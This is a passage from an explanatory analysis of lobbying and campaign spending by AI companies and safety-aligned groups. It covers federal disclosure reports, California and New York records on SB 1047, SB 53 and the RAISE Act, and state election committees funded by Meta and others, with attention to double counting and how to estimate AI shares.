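| | Company's own report | Outside firms' income | Incorrect sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $0.49 million | $2.09 million | 31% |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $0.33 million | $1.33 million | 33% |

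The correct totals are in the first column. Subtracting the second column from the first gives roughly what each company spent on its own staff and other costs, about $1.1 million for Anthropic and $0.7 million for OpenAI.

The $7.5 million figure for the third quarter may include double counting. If it was a 22 percent increase, the same method would put the three companies' second-quarter spending at about $6.1 million, but their own reports for that quarter total only $4.4 million. Outside firms' fees could explain the $1.7 million difference, since Anthropic and OpenAI alone paid such firms $820,000 in the first quarter. Later amendments could also explain some of it. If double counting is the cause and its share stayed the same, the three companies actually spent about $5.4 million in the third quarter. The growth rate could still be roughly right, because the same error would affect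 both quarters.

When a client has no lobbyists of its own, the total should include outside firms' income, because the client files no report that would cover it. Sources disagree about when Anthropic began lobbying, probably because it relied on outside firms in 2023 and registered its own lobbyists later. Issue One dates the start to March 2024, while the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* counts $210,000 for 2023.

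Trade association dues create a smaller overlap. Both the member and the association report the part of the dues that pays for lobbying. In Issue One's second-quarter figures, the associations TechNet and NetChoice spent $500,000 between them. Even if all of that came from companies on the list, counting it twice would inflate the quarter's total by only about 2 percent.

A company's total can instead be too low if it leaves out subsidiaries. For 2025, Raw Story gives Issue One's total for Alphabet as $16.62 million, while *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives Bloomberg's as $13.10 million. Alphabet reports through subsidiaries such as Google and YouTube, according to Fortune (2026), so the lower total probably leaves some of them out. The same omission could explain why the *Financial Times* figure for Google in the first half of 2026 was $6.5 million, while Issue One's quarterly figures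 for Alphabet add up to $9.4 million.

### Estimating how much of the lobbying concerns AI

LDA reports don't break down spending by issue, so any figure for "AI lobbying" depends on a rule the analyst chose. Anthropic's second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026) shows how much that rule can matter, even for a company that does little besides AI.

The report has a page for each of seven issue areas: the computer industry, science and technology, defense, health, consumer safety, energy, and labor. The computer industry page lists 25 specific issues. The science page repeats all 25, and the other five pages repeat some of them. Of the 25, 23 mention AI by name. The other two concern export controls, one of them together with distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Three possible rules give these results for the company's $1.97 million:

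| Rule | AI share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Count the whole total | 100% | $1.97 million |
| Weight the 25 issues equally and count those that name AI | 92% | $1.81 million |
| Split the total equally among the seven areas and count only the computer and science pages | 29% | $0.56 million |

A reasonable range is $1.81 million to $1.97 million. The high estimate is probably closer, because an AI company's interest in export controls and distillation is mostly about AI. The third rule gives an absurd result because it doesn't count lobbying on AI in health care or military AI as AI lobbying. Congress.wiki, a website that profiles lobbying clients, splits filings this way, dividing each filing's amount evenly across its issues to rank the issues. That may be adequate for ranking topics, but it isn't suitable for measuring AI lobbying.

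Even the narrow range depends on assuming that the company spent about the same on each issue. Readers can't check this from the report, because each bill gets one line, whether it took up most of a lobbyist's quarter or came up in a single meeting. Not all of the $1.8 million or more went to lobbying on safeguards, since Anthropic also lobbied on government procurement, energy infrastructure and the federal budget.

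The uncertainty is much larger for companies with other businesses. Axios lists content moderation, digital taxes, trade, privacy and online safety among the issues that Meta, Amazon, Google, Apple and Microsoft lobby on. The six companies in the earlier table spent about $18.7 million in the second quarter, of which Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft account for $14.3 million. Counting the other three companies in full, the AI total changes as follows:

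| Assumed AI share at Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft | AI lobbying by all six companies |
|---|---|
| 25% | $8.0 million |
| 50% | $11.6 million |
| 75% | $15.1 million |
| 100% | $18.7 million |

None of these percentages comes from a filing. An analyst could read the three companies' reports and count the lines that mention AI, but giving each line equal weight is less reliable when the other lines cover unrelated subjects such as taxes. It is safer to publish the full total and describe it as lobbying on all subjects by companies that develop AI.

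Analysts who want a figure for the whole economy face the same problem, because no client reports a separate sum for AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) uses the contents of the reports to estimate that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. Because this figure measures lobbyists' earnings, adding it to the companies' own totals would count many fees twice.

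### Totals for safety-aligned groups

Published totals for safety-aligned groups are harder to compare because they cover different periods and sometimes have the same double-counting problem. The figures below come from the groups' filings or from Legis1, a website that summarizes lobbying reports.

| Group | Reported lobbying | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | $2.81 million | April 2024 to about January 2026 |
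| Center for AI Policy | $531,720, including $74,165 in the second quarter of 2025 | 2024 to June 2025 |
| Encode AI | $50,000 | Second quarter of 2025 |
| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | $110,000 or $220,000, on unspecified issues | Second quarter of 2026 |

Americans for Responsible Innovation is the largest of these, but its $2.81 million total needs checking because it may count some fees twice. Legis1 lists $980,000 of the total as fees to three outside firms. Most of the remaining $1.83 million probably comes from the group's own reports, which should already include those fees. The correct total is about $1.83 million if Legis1 added the firms' reports to the group's, or $2.81 million if it used only the group's own reports.

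The Center for AI Policy's total comes from eight filings, although there were only six quarters from January 2024 through June 2025. The extra filings could be registrations, which would add nothing to the total, or amended reports, which could repeat an earlier amount.

Legis1 also found two second-quarter reports for the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, both for $110,000 and from the same lobbying firm with the same four lobbyists. A firm should file only one report per client each quarter, so the second is probably an amendment or a duplicate, and the total is more likely $110,000 than $220,000. The form's amendment box could settle this. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funds work on AI risk among many other causes. The two reports don't specify an issue, so even the lower sum can't safely be counted as AI lobbying.

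Encode AI (2025) used Method A, so its $50,000 figure leaves out any state lobbying and grassroots campaigns. Congress.wiki lists the group's total as $90,000 over three filings, but that can't be converted into an annual rate without the filing dates.

In the second quarter of 2025, Encode and the Center for AI Policy together reported about $124,000 in lobbying spending. Stan's figures imply that OpenAI spent a little over $600,000 in the same quarter, about five times as much. This comparison leaves out Americans for Responsible Innovation and every company except OpenAI, so it doesn't show how the two sides' total spending compares.

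A matching total for the third quarter of 2026 would require each group's LD-2 report for that quarter. The search should include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and ControlAI, which campaign on the risks of advanced AI, and reports from outside lobbying firms for any group without its own lobbyists. The total would depend on whether Anthropic, which funds Public First Action, counts as part of the AI industry, the safety-aligned side or both. Anthropic's $1.97 million in lobbying spending for the second quarter of 2026 is more than Americans for Responsible Innovation may have spent in nearly two years.

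## Reading state lobbying records in the California and New York AI bill fights

In California and New York, lobbying reports must list the bills that a company or group tried to influence, but not how much it spent on each one. A reader can find out that Google lobbied on a California AI bill and how much it spent on all its California lobbying that quarter, but has to estimate how much of that spending concerned AI.

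Three bills on the most advanced AI models show the limits of such estimates. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to test large models for serious harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, a narrower California bill on publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, became law on September 29, 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which also covers safety plans and incident reports, in June 2025. Lobbying then shifted to Governor Kathy Hochul, who could still ask for changes.

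### What California filers report

California's Fair Political Practices Commission, which regulates campaigns and lobbying, explains the forms in its *Lobbying Manual* (2019). A company or group that employs a lobbyist or hires a lobbying firm is a "lobbyist employer" and files Form 635 by the end of the month after each quarter. Lobbying firms separately report what each client paid and which bills they worked on for that client. An organization with no lobbyist must still file a report for any quarter in which it spends $5,000 or more to influence state decisions, so a group that only buys advertising can appear in the records.

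Filers list only bills they "actively lobbied," which excludes bills they are only monitoring. A bill counts if someone from the organization or its lobbying firm communicated with an official to influence it, or had instructions to do so. An entry is therefore reasonable evidence of lobbying but, as in federal reports, doesn't show how much took place.

The manual includes a completed report for an invented trade association. The association spent $62,021.04 on its own lobbyists, $9,000 on a lobbying firm, $12,616.80 on "activity expenses" such as meals with officials, and $32,919.12 on "other payments to influence," for a total of $116,556.96. The report lists five bills and one regulation but gives no amount for any of them. The lobbying firm's report shows that the $9,000 concerned only three of the five bills. As in federal reports, the client's total already includes that fee.

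"Other payments to influence" is often the most revealing line for a large campaign. It covers overhead, polling, advertising and efforts to get the public to contact officials. The first page of the report shows only the total, but the Fair Political Practices Commission's fact sheet *Lobbying* (2016) says private filers must use an attachment to name anyone they paid $2,500 or more in the quarter and add a code for the main purpose, such as A for advertising or R for research. The code applies to the whole payment, so in one of the fact sheet's examples, a $100,000 payment counts as advertising even though $10,000 of it bought strategy advice.

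California lobbying totals can include spending on public campaigns that many federal lobbying reports leave out, so a company's California and federal totals aren't directly comparable, even for the same quarter.

The reports are in Cal-Access, the California secretary of state's public database. According to the office's guide, *How do I find out the bills or administrative actions lobbied*, users choose an employer under "Lobbying Activity," then its filing history and a legislative session. The resulting page lists the bills by quarter and links to the original reports. Bulk data makes it easier to find everyone who lobbied on one bill. Every day, the free program *cal-access-lobbyist-employers* collects each employer's quarterly spending and the bills it lobbied on, so users don't have to download the state's full database of more than four gigabytes.

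Bill numbers can mislead in a bulk search. California Target Book, a political reference service, warns that filings give a bill's number without its session, and numbers repeat across sessions. Organizations also keep lobbying on bills after they become law. A chemical industry group's 2026 report, for example, mentions the implementation of SB 54, a law from 2022. A 2026 report that lists SB 53 may therefore concern the AI law's implementation or a different bill with the same number.

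### SB 1047 and Google's record quarter

OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed SB 1047, xAI supported it, and Anthropic hesitated over an earlier version before supporting it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*. The bill's sponsors, which in California are groups that help develop and promote a bill, included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action, according to InfluenceWatch.

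Google reported more than $10.7 million in California lobbying from July through September 2024, the last months of the fight over the bill. CalMatters (2024), a nonprofit news organization, found that this was the largest quarterly total by any organization in a decade. Google had averaged about $261,000 a quarter over the previous two quarters, according to LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024), a republished CalMatters story. Google's report mentioned more than 30 bills and did not break down the spending among them.

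The itemized payments show that most of this money went to a different fight:

| Google's California lobbying, July–September 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total reported | $10.7 million |
| Paid to the Computer & Communications Industry Association | $7.0 million |
| Paid to the California Taxpayers Association | $2.75 million |
| Left for SB 1047 and everything else | About $0.95 million |

The two associations spent $9.7 million on media consulting and ran advertisements against two bills that would have made large technology companies help pay for journalism. Excluding those payments, Google spent at most about $950,000 lobbying against SB 1047 that quarter, and probably much less, because the same money also paid for its direct lobbying on the journalism bills and more than two dozen others. If Google also listed SB 1047 in the first two quarters, those quarters would add about $520,000,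 raising the maximum to roughly $1.5 million by the time of the veto.

This calculation depends on CalMatters' account of the advertising. An analyst who isn't convinced that the associations spent all of Google's money on the journalism campaign should use the full $10.7 million as the ceiling for the quarter.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, told CalMatters that Google's lobbying at the Capitol against his bill "was not a tidal wave of activity" and that the company's opposition was more visible online. His account fits the lower figure. It is also fairly credible, because politicians have little reason to play down the pressure they faced, although he may not have known about every meeting. Google may also have spent money on online opposition that it didn't have to report as lobbying.

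Meta reported nearly $366,000 for the same quarter and Amazon more than $918,000. Each total belongs in a sum for SB 1047 only if the company's report lists the bill, which is likely for Meta because it publicly opposed the bill. Adding Meta's total to Google's adjusted figure gives a ceiling of about $1.3 million for the two companies. Without the adjustment, the ceiling would be about $11.1 million.

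A full sum would also include OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the bill's sponsors, counting each group's total lobbying spending for every quarter in which it listed SB 1047. OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in the spring of 2024, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers’ AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. CalMatters' two articles give no totals for the sponsors, so readers can't tell from them whether opponents outspent supporters.

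A search for lobbying on "AI bills" in general would produce a much larger and less useful number, because it would include bills such as one on discrimination by AI systems that was before the legislature at the same time as SB 1047. KQED reports that nearly 100 companies opposed the discrimination bill, including the insurer Blue Shield of California and the drug company Pfizer, and that SB 1047 drew opposition from a narrower range of industries.

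### How later coverage used the California totals

A year and a half later, Route Fifty (2026), a news site about state and local government, wrote that Google had spent $10 million in 2024 to defeat AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism. Google did lobby on both, but about 91 percent of its record quarter went to the two associations. Because the article combines the two issues, a reader could easily conclude that Google spent millions against SB 1047. The article also links Google's 2025 total of more than $3.5 million to technology budgets and generative AI. California reports don't divide spending by subject, so they can't support that link for the whole sum.

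Adding the associations' reports to Google's can also double-count money. Google's $10.7 million plus the $9.7 million that the associations spent on media consulting comes to $20.4 million, but nearly half of that total is Google's money counted again when the associations spent it.

News organizations' totals also cover different kinds of spending. Capitol Weekly's *Second quarter spending on lobbying firms tops $89 million* (2025) counts only payments to lobbying firms, while CalMatters' statewide total of nearly $168 million for the third quarter of 2024 covers all reported lobbying. Capitol Weekly's method suits an article about the lobbying business, but it would leave out Google's $9.75 million in payments to the associations. Its articles give the date on which the reporters collected the data, a practice worth copying because filers amend their reports and the totals change.

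### SB 53 changed during the session

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill. An early Senate committee analysis, available on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) page, shows that the bill would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and started planning a public computing cluster. The committee had received no opposition. Lawmakers later added a requirement to publish safety plans. They also added a requirement for outside audits from 2030, but then removed it. A company that listed SB 53 in the first quarter of 2025 was therefore lobbying on a different proposal from the one that passed.

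The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists 48 supporters and eight opponents as of September 9, 2025. The bill's sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. All eight opponents were business groups, including TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. No major AI developer appears under its own name on either list, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists Anthropic as a supporter.

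These lists record positions, so the count of 48 to eight doesn't measure spending. A group can support a bill by sending a letter. If it has no lobbyist and spends less than $5,000 on lobbying that quarter, it doesn't have to file a report. The lists are still the best starting point for a search in Cal-Access, because they show which side each filer was on.

The ceiling for SB 53 would be the sum of each filer's totals for the quarters from January through September 2025 in which it listed the bill, minus payments between filers and payments clearly meant for other bills. That ceiling would be nearly useless for some supporters, including the University of California and the California branch of the Service Employees International Union. CalMatters reported in 2024 that the union had spent nearly $82 million on state lobbying since 2005, or about $4 million a year. Counting a typical year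 of that spending as money for AI safeguards would be as misleading as counting Google's journalism advertising as money against them.

Published company totals for 2025 also don't show how much was spent lobbying on SB 53. The Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) gives more than $3 million for Google and nearly $5 million for Meta, but both figures include October through December, after SB 53 had become law. Both companies also listed AB 1064, a bill to protect children from AI chatbots, which took up lobbyists' time in the same months as SB 53.

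The Daily Journal used these totals to check Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's claim that social media companies had spent more than $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session. It found that both companies' spending jumped in the second half of the year and concluded that she had a point, though it warned that the numbers are hard to verify. The jump makes her claim plausible, but quarterly totals don't show how much was spent in a single week or on a single bill, so the reports can't confirm or refute the $1 million figure.

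### What New York filers report

New York collects reports from both lobbyists and the clients who pay them. The New York State Senate's *Bi-monthly reports of certain lobbyists* (2022) requires registered lobbyists who expect more than $5,000 a year in lobbying pay and expenses to report every two months, with each report due 15 days after the period ends. The New York State Senate's *Semi-annual reports* (2022) requires clients above the same threshold to report by July 15 and January 15. Both sets of reports cover the same fees, so a total should include only one set.

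New York State lets an organization that uses only its own staff as lobbyists skip the client report if it has filed its two-monthly reports (*N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 19 § 943.12*). An analyst who searches only the client data could therefore miss small advocacy groups that lobbied on a bill.

Both kinds of report list bill numbers and the person, organization or legislative body that the lobbyist approached. They also give the payee and purpose of each expense above $75, except for some items such as the lobbyist's travel and meals. New York regulates grassroots lobbying, which urges the public to contact officials, in the same way as direct lobbying, according to JD Supra's *Grassroots Lobbying in New York*.

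New York also requires a client to name its funders if it has spent more than $15,000 on lobbying in a year and lobbying in New York made up at least 3 percent of its total spending. The client must name each source that gave more than $2,500 toward the lobbying and give the amounts. Organizations that lobby for themselves follow the same rule.

Several exemptions weaken the disclosure rule. Membership dues don't count, so a trade association may have little to disclose. 501(c)(3) charities are generally exempt, which could hide the funders of research and advocacy groups that support AI safeguards. The state's ethics commission can also exempt donors who might face threats or reprisals. The rule may therefore reveal the most about new coalitions that depend on a few large gifts.

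### The RAISE Act

The American Innovators Network, which opposed the RAISE Act, is one such coalition. Its members include AI startups and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, according to Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator were backing a lobbying campaign for a veto.

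Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, published in October 2025, combined state disclosure records with advertising data to estimate what the network had spent:

| American Innovators Network in New York, 2025 | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with lobbying firms | More than $250,000 | Lobbying in Albany and across the state |
| Google advertisements since late June | Almost $60,000 | The RAISE Act |
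| Facebook advertisements, June to early August | $57,000 to almost $70,000 | The RAISE Act and other New York bills |

These amounts add up to at least about $365,000, but Transformer reported a total of "at least $300,000." The lower figure is sensible. One contract, with the firm J Strategies, included recruiting supporters and mobilizing them through social media and petitions, so the contracts may have paid for some of the advertising. Contracts also show what a client agreed to pay, and actual payments could be higher or lower.

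By early October, the network had spent roughly $60,000 to $380,000, or somewhat more, on the RAISE Act. The lower figure counts the Google advertisements, the only ones that clearly concerned the bill alone. The higher figure covers the whole campaign except advertisements on X, which doesn't publish spending data.

The network's later filings should replace this estimate. Its client report for July through December was due on January 15, 2026. Under New York's rules on public campaigns, that report should include advertisements that asked people to write to the governor, so adding Transformer's advertising figures to it would probably count the same spending twice. The network had almost certainly passed the $15,000 threshold for naming its funders. If the report doesn't name Andreessen Horowitz or Y Combinator, that may be because the network treated their payments as dues.

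Many other groups took part, including the trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, which asked Hochul to veto the bill. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes companies and universities, advertised against it, according to *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, a reposted article from The Verge. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) says that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York spending on bills such as the RAISE Act. That conclusion needs evidence beyond the spending totals, such as how many of the bills the companies listed concerned AI.

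On the other side, Transformer describes support from labor groups, startups, investors and AI researchers but gives no spending figures for them. A fair comparison would require searching the same reports for these supporters and counting their full totals for the same months. It should also include safety-aligned groups that lobby in Washington, such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Until someone does this, the figures for the American Innovators Network measure only one opponent's campaign and can't establish how the two sides' spending compares.

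In New York, reports through June mostly cover lobbying of the legislature, while those from July onward cover the campaign to influence Hochul. California's third quarter includes both the end of the legislative session and the governor's decisions, so Google's total for SB 1047 can't be divided between lobbying of the legislature and lobbying of the governor.

### What one state shows and the other does not

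| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting period | Three months | Two months for lobbyists, six for clients |
| Amount for each bill | No | No |
| Officials lobbied | Usually just "Legislature" or an agency | The person, organization or legislative body |
| Outside payments | Payee and purpose code from $2,500 | Payee and purpose above $75, with exceptions |
| Who funds a group's lobbying | Payments by members of a lobbying coalition | Sources above $2,500, with exemptions |
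| Supporters and opponents | Not in lobbying reports, but listed in bill analyses | Not in lobbying reports |

Trade association totals are hard to interpret in both states because they can include a great deal of spending on issues other than AI. If the Computer & Communications Industry Association listed SB 1047 in its report for the summer of 2024, an analyst who counted its whole total would misclassify Google's $7 million for the journalism fight as spending against AI safeguards. Analysts can best avoid this mistake by checking the association's itemized payments and the content of its advertisements.

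The opposite error is to search only for company names and miss lobbying that other groups did for them. The Almanac, a local newspaper in California, found no sign in filings that Google, OpenAI, Meta or Microsoft were lobbying directly on the data center bills in one legislative session. But business groups that represent them did report lobbying, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which had spent more than $100,000 on those and other bills. In New York, a search for Andreessen Horowitz alone could miss the American Innovators Network's contracts.

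The forms can sometimes connect a company to a group. In California, members of a lobbying coalition report what they paid it, and the coalition reports what it received, according to the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019). The manual specifically requires government agencies to itemize their association dues, so a private company's ordinary dues may not appear by name. In New York, *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 19 § 943.9* requires reports to name both the client that signed the contract and the "beneficial" client, on whose behalf the lobbying takes place.

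Reinvent Albany's *NY Should Report Lobbyists’ Positions on Bills, Like Other States* (2026) argues that New Yorkers can find out who lobbied on a bill but not whether they wanted it to pass. The group, which campaigns for open government, supports a bill that would require lobbyists to report their position. That bill had reached an Assembly committee by May 2026, according to the New York State Senate.

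For example, Anthropic would appear on a list of SB 53 filers in the same way as TechNet, which opposed the bill. Anthropic could also have listed SB 1047 both before and after deciding to support it, and the reports would not show the change. An analyst should label each filer "supported," "opposed" or "unknown" using a dated letter, memo or bill analysis, and leave the unknown filers out of both sides' totals.

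## Measuring AI money in state elections

By mid-March 2026, AI-linked super PACs had spent more than $2.8 million on candidates for Congress in Texas, and a committee backed by Meta had spent more than $1.2 million on primaries for state office. The Texas Tribune, which reported both figures, took the congressional figure from FEC filings. An analyst who searched only those filings would have missed the spending on state races, about 30 percent of the combined total.

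Committees that work on state races report to state agencies, such as the Texas Ethics Commission, or to the IRS, so searching federal election data for a company's name can miss the money it gives them. The contributions.fyi profile *Meta Platforms, Inc*, which is based on federal records, shows that Meta's PAC gave $663,200 to current members of Congress from 2021 to 2026. That is about 1 percent of the $65 million Meta put into its state committees for the 2026 elections.

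### Where state committees report

Meta describes its two largest committees as Section 527 organizations, named after the part of the tax code that gives tax-exempt status to groups whose main purpose is to influence elections. A 527 group that doesn't report to the FEC generally has to file Form 8872 with the IRS, listing its donors and payments. According to ProPublica's *California*, a page in its database of these forms, a group doesn't have to file the form if it works only on state or local races and regularly files public reports with a state. Some groups file with both the IRS and a state, so the same donation can appear in two databases.

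IRS reports can also be slow. Meta gave the American Technology Excellence Project $45 million on September 24, 2025, but the gift did not appear until the group's end-of-year report.

State rules differ from federal ones and from each other. An individual may give a California legislative candidate $5,900 per election, compared with $3,500 for a federal candidate. Some states also let corporations give directly to candidates, which federal law forbids. In California, a company that makes at least $1,000 in independent expenditures in a calendar year counts as a committee and must report them, according to a manual from the state's Fair Political Practices Commission. A company can therefore appear in the state's records as a donor, a committee or both.

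The labels on state data can mislead too. The San Francisco Ethics Commission's *November 03, 2026 Election* (2026), an online summary based on California's standard forms, calculates each committee's "Total Expenditures" from one schedule of the committee's regular report. That total excludes independent expenditures, which the site lists elsewhere, so it could omit most of the election spending by a committee that mainly buys advertising for candidates.

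### What Meta deposited and what its committees spent

When Meta launched the American Technology Excellence Project on September 23, 2025, it said it was putting "tens of millions" into the group, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025). The $45 million arrived the next day. Anastasakos describes Meta's $65 million as a pledge, but a committee can refund only money it has received, so the $25 million in refunds shows that Meta paid at least part of it.

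| Committee | Received from Meta | Refunded | Known payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Technology Excellence Project | $45 million | $22 million, July and August 2026 | Two payments of $2 million in February 2026 |
| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | $20 million | $3 million, August 2026 | About $1.2 million for Xavier Becerra and $602,000 for a housing measure |
| Forge the Future Project, Texas | $1.37 million, possibly through another committee | None reported | More than $1.2 million on state primaries |
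| Making Our Tomorrow, Illinois | Not known | None reported | About $0.3 million to $0.7 million on four races |

The Illinois range comes from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an unsigned tracker based on FEC, Texas and Illinois records. It put Meta's election spending at $1.9 million through June 22, 2026. Subtracting the Texas spending leaves at most about $700,000 for Illinois. The tracker's list of recent filings shows $286,000 in Illinois, in five entries from March 5 to March 16, but the list may not include every payment.

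Adding Becerra's $1.2 million brings the known spending on candidates to about $3.1 million. Meta's committees could have spent at most $40 million of the original $65 million, because they returned the rest. The gap is wide partly because the known spending leaves out most of California. Wolffe (2026), in *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election*, reports that a Meta-funded committee also supported legislative candidates, including Annalisa Perea of Fresno.

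The tracker describes both of Meta's large committees as "dormant," but that needs checking. ProPublica's data show that the American Technology Excellence Project made its two $2 million payments months before the tracker's closing date. The tracker also doesn't list California's database among its sources, so its "dormant" label is weak evidence that the California committee was inactive.

ProPublica's summary doesn't name the recipients of the two payments. They may have been Forge the Future, which supports Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which supports Democrats, since both began spending around that time. ProPublica separately lists $6 million in contributions from the American Technology Excellence Project to other 527 groups. Any of that money that went to Meta's other committees is a transfer.

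It is also unclear whether Forge the Future's $1.37 million was part of the $65 million. The tracker attributes the gift to Meta. ProPublica puts Meta's gifts to 527 groups at $46 million, about $1 million more than Meta gave the American Technology Excellence Project. The difference could reflect a separate gift to Forge the Future in Texas, which would raise Meta's total deposits to about $66.4 million, or gifts to unrelated 527 groups.

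Refunds can also inflate spending totals because they are payments out of a committee. An analyst who counts all outgoing money as election spending could include the $25 million that was returned to Meta.

### Shared committees and broad totals in California

Meta gave more than $25 million to 44 California committees in 2025, according to Route Fifty. Of that, $20 million went to its own committee and $5 million to California Leads. Google also gave California Leads $5 million, and the only other donor was the venture capital firm SV Angel. California Leads still had more than $9.5 million at the end of the year.

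Pasadena Now's *Big Tech Joins Big Oil As Big CA Politics Spenders* (2026), which republished CalMatters reporting, said technology companies "spent" $39 million to influence California politics in 2025. This widely published total combines campaigns, gifts to nonprofits and lobbying. Up to $29.5 million of it may still have been unspent at the end of the year, in the accounts of California Leads and Meta's own committee.

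Wolffe counts at least $50 million from Silicon Valley companies and investors for the 2026 legislative races. Johnson and Kimelman (2026), in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, found that technology interests supplied at least 20 percent of contributions to outside groups spending on those races. They also reported that total spending on the races had passed $128 million by October 29. The 20 percent is a share of contributions to outside groups, not of total spending, so the two figures can't be multiplied to conclude that technology companies spent about $26 million.

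Neither article reports AI money separately. The large donors Johnson and Kimelman name include Uber and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, as well as Google and Meta.

Some technology money also reaches candidates through committees that a search for AI would miss. On November 18, 2026, the FPPC listed the California Medical Association's independent expenditure committee as a $75,000 donor to a group supporting Assembly candidate David Penaloza. The medical committee's top donors were Meta and the Permanente Medical Group. California Leads gave the Penaloza group another $100,000.

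California Leads got almost all of its money from technology companies and investors, so it is reasonable to count its gift as theirs. The medical committee's $75,000 is harder to classify because doctors' groups also funded the committee and may have chosen Penaloza for reasons unrelated to technology. An analyst could report that sum separately as money from a mixed committee, without assigning Meta a share.

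### The California ballot measure

By December 2025, supporters had filed five proposed California ballot measures on AI, according to Ballotpedia (2025). One came from Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. It would have barred minors from using certain chatbots and set damages for harm caused by AI chatbots or social media. OpenAI had a competing proposal. On January 9, 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the two organizations had combined their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

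OpenAI pledged at least $10 million to the combined campaign, according to two people cited in The Gentle Light's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Reach Compromise on California Child-Safety Ballot Measure*. This figure is not a reported contribution.

The FPPC's November list contains no AI measure. The list covers only campaigns with a committee that raised at least $1 million, but a measure with $10 million from OpenAI would have met that threshold, so the combined measure almost certainly didn't reach the November ballot. Its supporters may still have spent money on drafting or collecting signatures, and the campaign's filings with the secretary of state would show that spending.

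OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $500,000 and Meta's California committee gave $602,000 to support Proposition 1, a bond for veterans' and affordable housing. A search by donor would find all three gifts, but counting them as spending on AI rules would be wrong.

A broader search for technology billionaires would distort the total much more. Building a Better California, whose top donors include Google co-founder Sergey Brin, gave more than $393 million to campaigns on six measures. Most of that money went toward opposing a one-time tax on certain individuals and trusts or supporting limits on new taxes. The FPPC also warns that its list can repeat a gift when one committee campaigns on several measures. For example, the same $32.4 million from supporters of the one-time tax appears under Propositions 40, 41 and 42.

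### State spending by the two networks

Leading the Future's $3 million gift to American Mission Florida is the clearest link between its federal network and a state election. The Tech Oversight Project predicted in April that the committee would spend the money on the governor's race, but only Florida's records can show whether it did.

The network also endorsed 16 Republican state legislators in eight states in May 2026, according to the unsigned tracker. It planned to support them through issue advertising by its nonprofit, Build American AI, but disclosed no amounts. Public First, on the safety-aligned side, similarly endorsed Marsha Blackburn for governor of Tennessee and funded a "six-figure" issue advertisement, which could mean anything from $100,000 to $999,999.

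State campaign databases may omit these advertisements if state law doesn't classify them as election spending. Recording the advertisements as known activity with an unknown or approximate cost is better than entering zero, which would wrongly imply that the groups spent nothing.

### Building a multi-state total

An analyst can build a total as follows:

1. **Choose a closing date and a measure.** Money deposited, money spent on candidates and money spent on ballot measures need separate columns.
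2. **Search by committee.** Include former names and abbreviations, and check both state and IRS records.
3. **Search by donor.** Use legal names as well as familiar ones. California lists OpenAI as "OpenAI OpCo, LLC" and Anthropic as "Anthropic PBC."
4. **Search by treasurer, address and consultant.** These can reveal committees with unfamiliar names. Republican strategist Brian Baker, for example, helps run the American Technology Excellence Project and also spoke for Meta's effort in Texas, according to Particle.news' *Meta Launches $65 Million State-Level Election Effort to Back Pro‑AI Candidates*.
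5. **Separate donors from payees.** Transparency USA's *Meta Platforms Inc* lists nearly $4.6 million paid to Meta by the campaign for California's Proposition 50. This was money Meta received, probably for advertising, so it isn't a political gift from the company.
6. **Remove transfers and duplicate records.** If the total includes American Mission Florida's spending, it shouldn't also include the $3 million from Leading the Future. Gifts that appear in both IRS and state data should count once.
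7. **List every state not checked.** A missing search result is different from a search that found no spending.

The published figures are enough for a partial table, but their dates don't match:

| State | Known amount | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | More than $1.2 million from Meta's committee | Spending after the March primaries |
| Illinois | About $0.3 million to $0.7 million from Meta's committee | Full state filings and the general election |
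| California | About $1.2 million from Meta's committee for Becerra | Legislative races and spending by shared committees |
| Florida | $3 million transferred by Leading the Future | How much American Mission Florida spent, and on whom |
| Tennessee | $100,000 to $999,999 from Public First | The exact cost and whether any state filing covers it |
| Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Mississippi, Pennsylvania and Utah | Build American AI announced support, with no amounts | State filings and advertising records |
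| Other 39 states | Not checked | Committees, donors and treasurers |

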